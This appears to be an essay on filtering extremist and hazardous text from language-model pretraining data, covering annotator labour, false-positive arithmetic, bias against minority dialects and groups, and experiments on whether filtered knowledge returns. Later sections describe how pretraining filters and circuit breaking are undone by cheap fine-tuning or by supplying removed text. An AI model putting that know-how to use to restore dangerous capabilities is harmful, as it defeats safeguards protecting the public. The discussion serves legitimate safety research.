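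Rewriting documents to get more variety would also cause problems, because the original label may no longer fit. A lecture based on a virology paper can keep the paper's label because it contains the same knowledge. But if a model turns a manifesto into a lecture or a news article, the result may well explain the manifesto, and developers want to keep explanations. Such rewrites could be useful as negative examples, but somebody would have to check whether each one should be kept or filtered out.

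The rule about chunks would also need to change, because one quoted page of *Mein Kampf* could get a 600-page biography of Hitler removed, and the annotated Munich edition would certainly be removed. It would be better to assess the quotation together with the surrounding text, or to remove only the chunk. With a threshold of about 1 percent, the classifier would also remove almost any document it was not nearly certain should be kept, including much of the scholarship.

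Finally, developers would need another source of labels, because no exam on extremism comes with a ready-made collection of unwanted texts. Llama 3.3 70B, which labelled the web pages for *Deep Ignorance*, gave contradictory answers when Nikolaev and Mattheis asked it to recognise extremism. A better model could judge all the escalated documents instead of a sample, but that would take a lot of computation. If the documents escalated from the main corpus were of average length, processing them with a 70-billion-parameter model would take roughly a fifth as much computation as O'Brien and colleagues used to train their whole model. That fraction would be quite modest for a much larger training run.

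### The annotators

Human labellers normally work from written guidelines. Ngo and colleagues defined each of their categories and gave examples for three. They classed an encyclopedia article on the history of racism in North America as expository, a website criticising racist practices as counterspeech, and white supremacist propaganda as harmful. Mattheis instead derived categories from the texts themselves.

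Labeling guidelines never cover every case. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, describes an annotator who asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label a story as sexual violence when the rape victim in it later seemed to consent. The documents that TIME saw contain no reply. Annotators who decide such a case differently give the classifier contradictory examples. Even if they all agree, the classifier learns their shared assumption, including any bias.

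The annotator in that case worked for Sama, a San Francisco company with offices in Nairobi. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some with graphic descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture. Around three dozen workers labelled them in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI confirmed to TIME that the work contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content and to efforts to remove such content from training data.

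Perrigo drew on payslips, internal documents and interviews with four of the workers. Sama and OpenAI disputed parts of their account:

| | Workers and documents | The companies |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 (Sama) |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 (Sama); no targets set by OpenAI |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; one worker refused individual sessions | Individual and group sessions available at any time (Sama) |

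By the workers' figures, they had two to four minutes for each passage, and some passages were well over 1,000 words long. That leaves little time to tell whether a text is propaganda or a report about propaganda. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, and Sama said this rate also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. The lowest-paid workers got a monthly bonus of about $70 because of the explicit material.

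All four workers described lasting mental harm. One had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse. Sama ended the contracts in February 2022, eight months early. This spared workers from reading more of the texts, but most of them moved to jobs without the bonus and others lost their jobs. One told TIME that the work had been a way to provide for their families.

Conditions do not seem to have improved much since. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports from Nairobi that data labellers often earn a few dollars a day, working under algorithmic managers and strict non-disclosure agreements. One of them, Michael Geoffrey Asia, spent eight hours a day annotating pornography for an AI data company, then worked a second job posing as a sex chatbot. Asia developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. Asia is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association,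 which campaigns for better pay and mental health care and an end to the secrecy.

Other accounts describe similar complaints, including an AFP report in Dawn, *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). Nabiswa writes in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former workers in Kenya are seeking accountability for what they call exploitative conditions. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, 19 workers from six countries, including Venezuela, Syria and Germany, have researched and described their own workplaces.

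This evidence comes mainly from workers who came forward, so it can't show how typical their experiences are, and little of it is about filtering pretraining data. But labelers have to read extremist texts to label them, and people who did a lot of similar reading say it harmed them, which is a good reason to let models do more of this work.

### What people still decide

As of 2026, models do most of the labelling in the pipelines that developers describe publicly, and people check or correct the labels. Some of the clearest examples come from related work on fine-tuning data and on classifiers that screen users' requests.

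*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) explains that volunteers for the open model Apertus labelled only a representative subset of its fine-tuning data. The developers used those labels to compare several classifiers, chose one based on Qwen3-32B, and used it to label all the data.

People can also concentrate on the doubtful cases. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) trained three small models to estimate the probability that a request was harmful, averaged their estimates, and gave human annotators only the requests that scored between 0.35 and 0.65. *DT-Guard* (2026) started with 1.9 million examples that already had safety labels, had a model relabel them, and kept those whose two labels matched. The others went through several rounds of voting and expert checks. In the end, 58 percent of the examples remained.

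Sending only doubtful cases to people spares them much of the reading, but the passages they still read are harder to judge. With extremist texts, these would include "borderline" writing and political disputes in unfamiliar countries, and a worker with three minutes per passage could not settle many of them. This approach also leaves the filter's confident mistakes undiscovered unless someone reads a random sample of the other passages.

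People also write the prompt that defines the category, pick the examples that test the judge, set the threshold and decide whether a rule does more good than harm. At Reflection, a program proposed simple filtering rules and ranked them by how much they raised the average quality score relative to the amount of text they removed. Staff then read what each leading rule would remove and keep, and sometimes passed over the top-ranked rule or adjusted its threshold.

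Such decisions now affect many more labels than an annotator's did. When one of Sama's workers misjudged a passage, the classifier got one bad example among tens of thousands. A badly worded sentence in a judge's prompt, such as one that treats any sympathetic portrait of an extremist as support, can produce the same error in several hundred thousand labels, and the classifier trained on them will repeat it across the whole corpus.

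## What do filters get wrong?

When a filter's target is rare, most of the documents it removes can be harmless, even if the filter is good. Suppose that 1 document in 2,000 is extremist, roughly the rate that Nikolaev and Mattheis estimated for Dolma. A million documents then include 500 extremist ones. A classifier that catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the rest will remove 475 extremist documents and 9,995 harmless ones, a precision of 4.5 percent.

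The wrong removals are called false positives, and the 25 extremist documents that the classifier misses are false negatives. If π is the share of documents that are extremist, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless documents that the classifier flags, then

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

When π is tiny, *f* has to be tiny too, or the second term in the denominator will be much larger than the first. Developers can lower *f* by raising the threshold for removal, but the classifier then misses more of the documents it is meant to catch. The table shows this trade-off for a million documents and a hypothetical classifier whose scores for harmless and extremist documents form two bell curves of equal width. The second row is the example above.

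| Share of harmless documents flagged | Extremist documents removed | Extremist documents missed | Harmless documents removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 495 | 5 | 49,975 | 1% |
| 1% | 475 | 25 | 9,995 | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 405 | 95 | 1,000 | 29% |
| 0.01% | 300 | 200 | 100 | 75% |

To make three out of four removals correct, the developers would have to leave 40 percent of the extremist documents in the corpus.

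Test results can hide this problem, because test sets usually contain far more harmful text than the web does. *Baszta* (2026), a report on a Polish classifier that screens users' requests, used one test set that was 43.7 percent harmful. On a set like that, the classifier in the example would have a precision of almost 99 percent. An earlier evaluation on real requests, only a few percent of which were harmful, found precision of 11.4 percent for one broad classifier and 31.6 percent for another. Extremist documents are much rarer in a corpus than harmful requests were in that traffic.

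A second check helps because about 1 in 22 of the flagged documents is extremist, compared with 1 in 2,000 of all documents. A second classifier that was just as accurate and made unrelated mistakes would confirm 451 extremist documents and 100 harmless ones, for a precision of 82 percent. But two classifiers often make the same mistakes. In the Dolma study, Gemma wrongly flagged at most 0.2 percent of the harmless documents, a far lower rate than in the example, and GPT-4o mini rechecked its results. Yet only 16 of the 30 texts the expert read contained extremism or hate speech.

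### An audit of one classifier

An audit in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* shows similar arithmetic in a real corpus. The classifier rates each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe), and it rated 1.0 percent of documents as severe. When Claude Opus 4.6, a far more capable model, rated a sample of those documents again, it confirmed only 2.7 percent as severe and rated 61 percent as 0 or 1. Another 36 percent fell above 1 but below 5, so some of those documents may still have been worth removing.

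If the sample was typical, the classifier wrongly rated just under 1 percent of all documents as severe, which is almost exactly the error rate in the example. Only about 1 document in 3,700 was rated severe and confirmed to be so. The classifier's low precision therefore doesn't mean it is unusually bad. Many of its false positives were also documents that no one would miss, such as search-engine spam, lists of piracy keywords and domain registration records.

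The lower ratings had the same problem. Claude gave a lower score to 85 percent of the documents that the classifier had rated 3 and to 98 percent of those it had rated 4. Claude rated only 3 of 1,000 documents from these two levels as severe. The researchers accepted this because they mainly used the ratings to choose documents for annotation, where a false positive only led a model to add a moral comment to a harmless page. They also trained a comparison model without any document rated 3 or higher, which excluded 5.5 percent of the tokens. In that case, each false positive wrongly removed a document.

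This audit used one model to judge another, without human labels. It also covered only documents rated 3 or higher, so it can't show how many harmful documents the classifier rated as safe.

### Whose writing disappears

Some groups lose much more to wrong removals than others. The best-known example is C4, a corpus that Google cleaned with a list of banned words. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt it with and without the list. The list removed 30 million of 395 million documents (about 8 percent), but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21 percent). The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, probably because a long document has more chances to contain a banned word.

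Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31 percent of the documents, were mainly sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. The list was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. The researchers read a small sample of these pages and found that most were offensive or sexual, but 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were neither.

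They also used a program trained on tweets to estimate each document's dialect. The list removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent of those in white-aligned English. The list reduced African American English from about 0.11 percent of the corpus to 0.07 percent. Its share was already very small without the list, so most of the scarcity has other causes, one of which may be that the program works poorly on web pages.

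Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven filters on newer data. They took five samples of about 100,000 English documents each from an August 2024 web crawl. The samples averaged 128,000 mentions of people each. They matched the names to a database of 10.8 million people, which gave each person's gender and origin. The table shows the percentage of mentions each filter removed. "Post-colonial" here includes people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

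| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| HateBase word list | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Perspective | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| profanity-check | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 12.7 | 15.1 | 11.2 | 17.2 |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 33.1 | 44.6 | 33.4 | 42.6 |

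The word lists and toxicity classifiers removed women more often than men of the same origin, except that Perspective removed post-colonial men and women equally often. Most of these percentages are small, but some of the ratios are large. For example, profanity-check removed Western women four times as often as Western men. Pornography partly explains this, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women the filters removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge that removing such text isn't necessarily bad. They did not check which removals were mistakes, so their figures show who becomes rarer in the corpus but don't measure how often the filters were wrong.

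The two quality filters removed men more often, and they removed little of the harmful text. The Wikipedia-based filter discarded about 15 percent of all sentences but kept at least 90 percent of the sentences the other filters had flagged as harmful.

### What human readers would have kept

For *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues asked people about the removals. Philosophers use "epistemic injustice" to mean wronging people as sources of knowledge, for example by discounting what they say. The researchers tested four pretraining filters on sentences from the same web crawl, along with three guardrails, which are models that check requests and answers while a chatbot is running.

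They found large differences between groups. C4's word list flagged 77 percent of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 61 percent of sentences that mentioned women and 47 percent of those that mentioned men. All three guardrails showed gaps in the same direction. But the researchers calculated these rates only on sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The rates therefore don't show how much more likely a filter is to flag any given sentence about a transgender person than one about a cisgender person.

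Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences, considering what harm could come from keeping or removing each one. They would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences the filters had flagged and 91.3 percent of those the guardrails had flagged. Dolma's toxicity classifier had flagged a sentence that explained how doctors examine warts.

The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these percentages aren't error rates for a whole corpus. The students also saw single sentences without the surrounding page, and they agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.46). Their judgments are a doubtful guide to extremist text. All three guardrails flagged a sentence that accused the US Democratic Party of letting in masses of foreigners to gain voters, but the students wanted to keep it because removing it would lose a political viewpoint. The claim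 resembles a well-known far-right conspiracy theory, so an expert using Mattheis's criteria might well have flagged it too.

The filters also missed some toxic text. Of the about 257,000 sentences that passed all four filters, one guardrail flagged 2,948 as toxic or demeaning, though some of those flags must be wrong too.

### Labels that depend on the labeller

Many of these differences begin with the people who label the training examples. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier on a widely used set of 25,000 labelled tweets. Among tweets that the annotators had considered harmless, it wrongly classified 46 percent of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9 percent of those in white-aligned English. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed the problem, because accuracy was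 higher on African American English, at 94 percent against 88 percent. The annotators had labelled most of the tweets in African American English offensive, so a classifier that usually predicted "offensive" usually matched their labels.

The researchers then tested whether context changes the labels by asking annotators whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. Without further information, annotators said yes for 42.5 percent of the tweets in African American English. This fell to 33 percent when the researchers told them the dialect, and to 30 percent when the researchers asked them to consider the writer's likely race. Web corpora rarely include such information, and annotators may not know the dialect well enough to recognise it.

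Annotators' ratings also vary with their beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 Americans rate 15 short posts and fill in questionnaires about their attitudes. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as much less racist (a correlation of −0.57) and posts in African American English as slightly more racist (0.09). A pilot test suggested that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts agree more with the ratings of people who hold such beliefs, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

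Two groups of annotators could work from the same excellent definition of extremist text and still produce different filters. Averaging the annotators' answers doesn't solve the problem if most of them make the same mistakes. Replacing them with a large model makes the labels more uniform, but developers still need human judgments to check whether the model is right. *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes a safety classifier, reports that many of the classifier's apparent false positives were cases where the benchmark's label was debatable.

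Biased labels also affect models directly. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways to reduce toxic output from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, after its pretraining. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One method roughly doubled perplexity on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but more than quadrupled it on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

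Making another method stronger widened the gap between dialects. GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English, and at the strongest setting it was almost 400 times as high. None of the four methods filters a pretraining corpus, but they all rely on examples that people labelled as toxic or harmless, as many pretraining filters do. Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to biases in those labels.

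### Why writing about extremism is at risk

A filter aimed at extremist text will make most of its important mistakes on other writing about extremism, which shares many of the same words and ideas. Of the 30 Dolma texts that two models flagged, four were news reports and one argued against extremism. GLiGuard's developers found a similar weakness in their classifier, which sometimes treats mentioning a sensitive subject as endorsing harm.

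News reports name extremist groups and quote their statements, often at length after an attack. Survivors describe violence in detail and repeat the threats and insults they heard. Survivors may not use the neutral phrases that mark a historian's account, so a classifier could easily label the quoted hatred as the writer's own. The students in the 2026 audit said they kept 16 of the sentences because they were first-person testimony.

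Counterspeech has to state a claim before rebutting it, and a sarcastic rebuttal may never say outright that the claim is false. A filter that checks only the opening of a page, or scores the page in short pieces, may score the claim without the rebuttal.

Scholarship is also at a disadvantage because it is long, as the long documents missing from C4 suggest, and because it has to use words that filters look for. The five HateBase entries that matched most often in Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples included "slave", which any history of slavery must use, and "married to".

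### Do wrong removals matter if data are plentiful?

Developers may reply that these mistakes do little harm, and for mistakes like the spam and registration records in the classifier audit, they seem to be right. In the example at the start, a filter with a precision under 5 percent still keeps 99 percent of the harmless documents. Losing a random 1 percent of a corpus with trillions of tokens should hardly affect the model.

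A filter with a low overall rate of wrong removals can still fail if its mistakes are concentrated in one subject. Suppose a million documents include 500 extremist ones and 3,000 that discuss extremism, matching the six-to-one ratio that Mendu and colleagues found for hate and violence. A filter that removed all 3,000 would wrongly remove only 0.3 percent of the harmless documents, but a model trained on the remaining text would have almost nothing from which to learn about extremism. Developers should therefore measure wrong removals separately for news, testimony, counterspeech and scholarship.

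The loss also depends on how often the same information appears elsewhere. Thousands of pages give the publication date of *Mein Kampf*, so a filter could remove many of them without much effect. But a survivor's account of one village may exist on a single page, and removing that page would remove the whole account from the training data.

Data are also less plentiful than the reply assumes. Dolma's developers rejected a stricter toxicity threshold partly because they needed the tokens. According to estimates cited in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, each year the supply of web text grows by about 3 percent, while pretraining computation grows about fourfold. The Dolma 3 mix already repeats its higher-quality documents between two and seven times. If a filter wrongly removes one of those documents, the model loses every repetition of it.

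How many wrong removals are acceptable depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that a document is unwanted, *h* the harm from keeping an unwanted document and *c* the cost of losing a harmless one. Removing the document is worthwhile if

*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

O'Brien and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0105 to filter out biology related to weapons. If the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, that threshold makes sense only if keeping one unwanted document is at least 94 times as bad as losing a harmless one. That ratio may be reasonable for a paper that could help someone make a biological weapon. It is much harder to justify for one more hateful blog post when the harmless documents at risk include survivors' testimony.

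## Does removing a subject remove the knowledge?

Models trained without text on a technical subject learn much less about it, and they do about as well as other models on most unrelated tests. But they usually pick up some of the subject from other documents, and they can learn the rest fairly quickly if they are later trained on the missing text. An ideology would probably be much harder to remove than a branch of science, because it comes up in so many kinds of writing.

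The best evidence comes from training two models from scratch with the same design, settings and number of tokens, but filtering the training data of only one. Any clear difference between their scores should come from the filter. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that such work is rare in public research because it is expensive and slow.

### How much knowledge is in a test score?

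In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic wanted a model that knew less about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They filtered the corpus with a small classifier trained to detect harmful information about these weapons. They built the filtered corpus from a larger pool of documents so that it would be the same size as the unfiltered one.

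The filter reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions related to such weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Chen and colleagues call this a 33 percent reduction, although 2.9 points is only about 9 percent of 33.7. They count only the part of each score above 25 percent, because each question has four options and a model that knew nothing would get a quarter of them right by guessing:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

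The filtered model kept about 67 percent of the advantage over guessing and lost about 33 percent.

This calculation makes sense if a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so

*k* = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

By this formula, the unfiltered model knew 11.6 percent of the answers and the filtered one 7.7 percent. The filter removed a third of the knowledge, but the unfiltered model knew little to begin with. The estimate is also imprecise. If the margins of ±0.4 points Chen and colleagues give for each score are standard errors, the true reduction could be from about 22 to 44 percent.

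At the chosen filtering threshold, scores did not drop significantly on any of the harmless tests, which covered prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, and ordinary chemistry and biology. Stricter filtering could have removed more, but it mainly damaged the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

Chen and colleagues tested several classifiers on documents written by a model. A large model following a written definition of harm did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.94 for the small classifier. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) But when they used the large model as a second check on the small one, the language model they trained scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the generated test documents. Developers therefore can't assume that the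 classifier with the best test score will produce the model that knows least about the filtered subject.

### Training without bioweapons biology

O'Brien and colleagues, who built the two-stage biology filter, ran a larger experiment and published many more details. Their models have 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from a web corpus called DCLM. Half of the last 50 billion was web text, and the other half was more specialised material, such as scientific papers, Wikipedia and practice instructions.

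O'Brien and colleagues' "strong" filter, which used only the blocklist, removed 8.4 percent of documents in the main phase and 9.4 percent in the final phase. Their "weak" filter added the classifier in the final phase, which cut removals in that phase to 5.0 percent. They replaced the removed documents with others that contained blocklisted terms but had passed the classifier, so the model was still trained on about as much science.

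They also had to fix the test, because a model could score 46 percent on the original biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. They discarded the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. A second version, with 1,076 questions, presents each option separately. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each one, adjust for length, and count the most probable as its choice.

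The scores below, in percent, come from the models' download page, EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. The last column shows an unfiltered model after "circuit breaking", a form of post-training that scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. The version of circuit breaking used here also trains the model against simulated attacks.

| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter | Unfiltered, with circuit breaking |
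|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 34.0 | 35.4 | 27.4 |
| Weapons-related biology, options scored separately | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 | 42.7 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4 | 76.9 | 75.7 | 76.2 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 54.1 | 47.3 | 51.9 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.8 | 55.8 | 55.9 | 54.9 |

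Both filtered models did about as well as guessing when the researchers scored the options separately, but better than guessing on ordinary multiple choice. In that format, after allowing for guesses, the weak filter removed about half of the knowledge and the strong filter about 42 percent. With 868 questions, the difference between the two filters could easily be chance. Some of what remains may be knowledge from general biology, and some may be skill at picking the most plausible of four answers.

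The general scores barely changed, although the filter discarded about one document in twelve. The one large change, a seven-point gain on LAMBADA with the weak filter, probably has little to do with filtering. The unfiltered model's LAMBADA score fell from 63 to 47 percent during the final phase of training, so factors other than filtering affect it.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false biology. They had a language model rewrite the removed papers to include errors, then added the rewritten papers to the final phase of training. This did not clearly help, and it often raised scores on the biology questions. They suspect that even false text about biology made the model familiar enough with the subject to spot likely answers.

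### Teaching the model what it missed

Filtering matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering withstands such training by fine-tuning their filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from the collection of test-related papers. Scores rose but stayed below those of the unfiltered model. By contrast, the effect of circuit breaking soon disappeared, even when the fine-tuning text was ordinary Wikipedia articles, which did not change the filtered models' biology scores.

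305 million tokens is only about 0.055 percent of the models' pretraining data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run costs about $50 and that undoing the filter would cost less than $100. The second figure assumes that 305 million tokens are enough for a full recovery, which O'Brien and colleagues did not observe, but a few more runs would still be cheap.

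O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be harder to get than the computing power. The papers and test questions they used, part of a larger collection, cost more than $200,000 to put together. That is a real obstacle to restoring a model's knowledge of bioweapons, but hardly one to restoring its knowledge of *Mein Kampf*, which is free online.

A user can also supply the missing information directly. The researchers had a model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of removed papers, then tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when they were given it. So the filter removed facts but left the ability to read and reason about the subject, which is a weakness if the model has a search tool. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstracts, but none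 of the defences, alone or combined, worked against someone who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

### Hiding words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, but an article about growing vegetables indoors may mention food poisoning in a single sentence. Models can learn from such fragments. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from English pages that occasionally quoted a French phrase. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens, with medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the closely related subject to keep.

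To get labelled examples, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a single recognisable subject. One language model described what each feature responds to, and another sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After discarding unreliable descriptions, they had 600 medical features. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. Then they added any neighbouring token that activated at least one, and repeated this step until the labels stopped changing. This labels the whole phrase "insert the catheter" as medical, not only the last word.

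They labelled 8.2 million tokens in this way and trained a small classifier on them. The classifier reads the text in both directions, because only the surrounding words show whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program. It reached an F1 score of 0.89 on web pages.

They then trained language models on the filtered text in one of two ways. With "loss masking", the model reads the medical tokens, but the training program does not penalise it for predicting them badly. If *m*ₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other, the total penalty for a text with tokens *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on is

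−Σ *m*ₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

The model is never trained to produce medical words, but it can still learn something from reading them, because they help it predict the words that follow. With "removal", Rathi and Radford also replaced each medical token with a placeholder, which hides the medical content more completely but leaves gaps in the sentences.

One study compared token filtering with document filtering by training models of 521 million parameters at a range of filtering thresholds. For the same loss of ability to predict medical text, token filtering harmed the models' ability to predict biology papers less than document filtering did.

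Their best-known result is a "compute slowdown". They measured how well a filtered model predicted medical text, then estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 as much computation to match the model trained with token removal, and about 1/30 as much to match the one trained with document filtering. The slowdown increased with model size for both kinds of filtering, so both became more effective as models grew.

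The figure of 7,000 is less dramatic than it sounds, because predictions improve slowly as computation increases, so a moderate difference in predictions can correspond to a very large ratio of computation. The figure also seems to be an extrapolation. For models trained this way, computation grows roughly with the square of model size, so the largest model used only about 900 times as much computation as the smallest, which had 61 million parameters. Reaching 7,000 requires extending the trend well below the smallest model.

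The other tests are easier to interpret and show that the filtered models knew very little medicine. The 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on questions from Indian and US medical exams. Their scores in other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably change, except that token filtering slightly reduced biology scores. Rathi and Radford also asked the models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. In the 3 February 2026 version of their paper, they describe the token-filtered models' answers as 10 times less correct in the text and up to 20 times less correct in a figure caption.

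Removing a subject from the corpus does not teach a model to say that it has no information. Models trained on the filtered data still answered questions about the missing subject. Some answers were gibberish, and one called bone cysts a type of bacteria. Others were fluent but false, such as one that listed cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips.

Filtering a subject out of the training data may make it easier to teach a model to refuse questions about that subject. Rathi and Radford trained filtered and unfiltered models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary requests. The token-removal model then refused new health questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering generalised badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

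The filtered models could also still recognise medical text. A simple classifier using their internal activity separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as one using an unfiltered model's, and the gap shrank as models grew. But the filtered models were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the models learn to separate text that resembles their training data from text that doesn't, which is enough to identify medical text but not to tell one branch of medicine from another.

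### Bigger models

Researchers have since confirmed that filtering affects bigger models more, but also that retraining can reverse it with little data. Maiwald and colleagues studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. They removed viral proteins from the training data and compared models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models' predictions of the effects of mutations in viral proteins improved only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered models' did. For other proteins, they improved 99 percent as much. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost ability and cost no more than about $80 in computing time, even for the largest model.

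At 1 billion parameters, medical filtering looks even weaker. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of a web corpus. Their filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model, while in the biology experiment 305 million tokens were not enough to recover fully. The models and subjects differ, but the choice of test probably explains much of the contrast. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by quickly picking up their vocabulary and phrasing, even if it learns few facts, but it needs the facts to answer exam questions.

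Glarou and Jaggi made their model more resistant by also training it, at regular intervals, to get worse at predicting some of the removed documents. It then needed 2.1 million tokens, about 20 times as many. But on medical questions, its advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of the longest fine-tuning run.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained 7-billion-parameter models on web text but masked the loss on the names of capital cities wherever they appeared soon after the name of the country. When they later restored these tokens to training, the most advanced versions of the models learned the capitals with 1 to 2 percent of the data that a new model would need. From the same starting point, one of the models needed 12 times as much data to learn a list that assigned the capitals to the wrong countries,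 so it had probably already learned something about the correct pairs.

Marosi and Antal found the same pattern when they removed almost all documents about the programming language Rust. At first, 18 percent of the filtered model's Rust programs compiled, compared with 45 percent for an unfiltered model. After further training on the unfiltered corpus, equal to 13 percent of the original training, the figures were 37 and 41 percent. They conclude that filtering delays a capability, and that generally more capable models need less of the missing data to acquire it. O'Brien similarly predicted on the forum LessWrong that aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

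But keeping knowledge out of a model is still more durable than removing it afterwards. In Marosi and Antal's chess experiments, models that had never trained on a skill usually needed 5 to 20 times as much data to acquire it as models that had learned it and then lost it through later training. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-removal model needed 13 times as much fine-tuning as the scrambled model to catch up with the unfiltered one, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much as the scrambled model.

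All of these models are small by the standards of commercial systems. The larger of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models has about 120 billion parameters, and OpenAI wrote in the models' documentation that it had filtered their training data for hazardous biological knowledge. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite a study that found this kind of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. They add that developers rarely disclose how much text they remove, so it is hard to tell whether the method fails in large models or OpenAI's filter missed too much.

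### Why an ideology is harder to remove

None of these experiments removed an ideology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on biology because the knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, and they do not expect it to work as well on general tendencies such as toxicity. Casper and colleagues similarly read the research as showing that removing a whole field of science or engineering can have a lasting effect, but removing narrower scientific topics or text related to toxicity does not.

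Knowledge of an extremist ideology is spread across many kinds of documents, whereas a laboratory technique for altering a virus may appear in a few dozen papers and almost nowhere else. Nazi beliefs about race, for example, appear in school textbooks, encyclopedias, trial reports, memoirs, novels, film reviews and news articles about neo-Nazis. Even a perfect filter for pages that promote hate or violence would leave the far more numerous pages that discuss them, so a model would still learn what extremists believe, which many developers would welcome.

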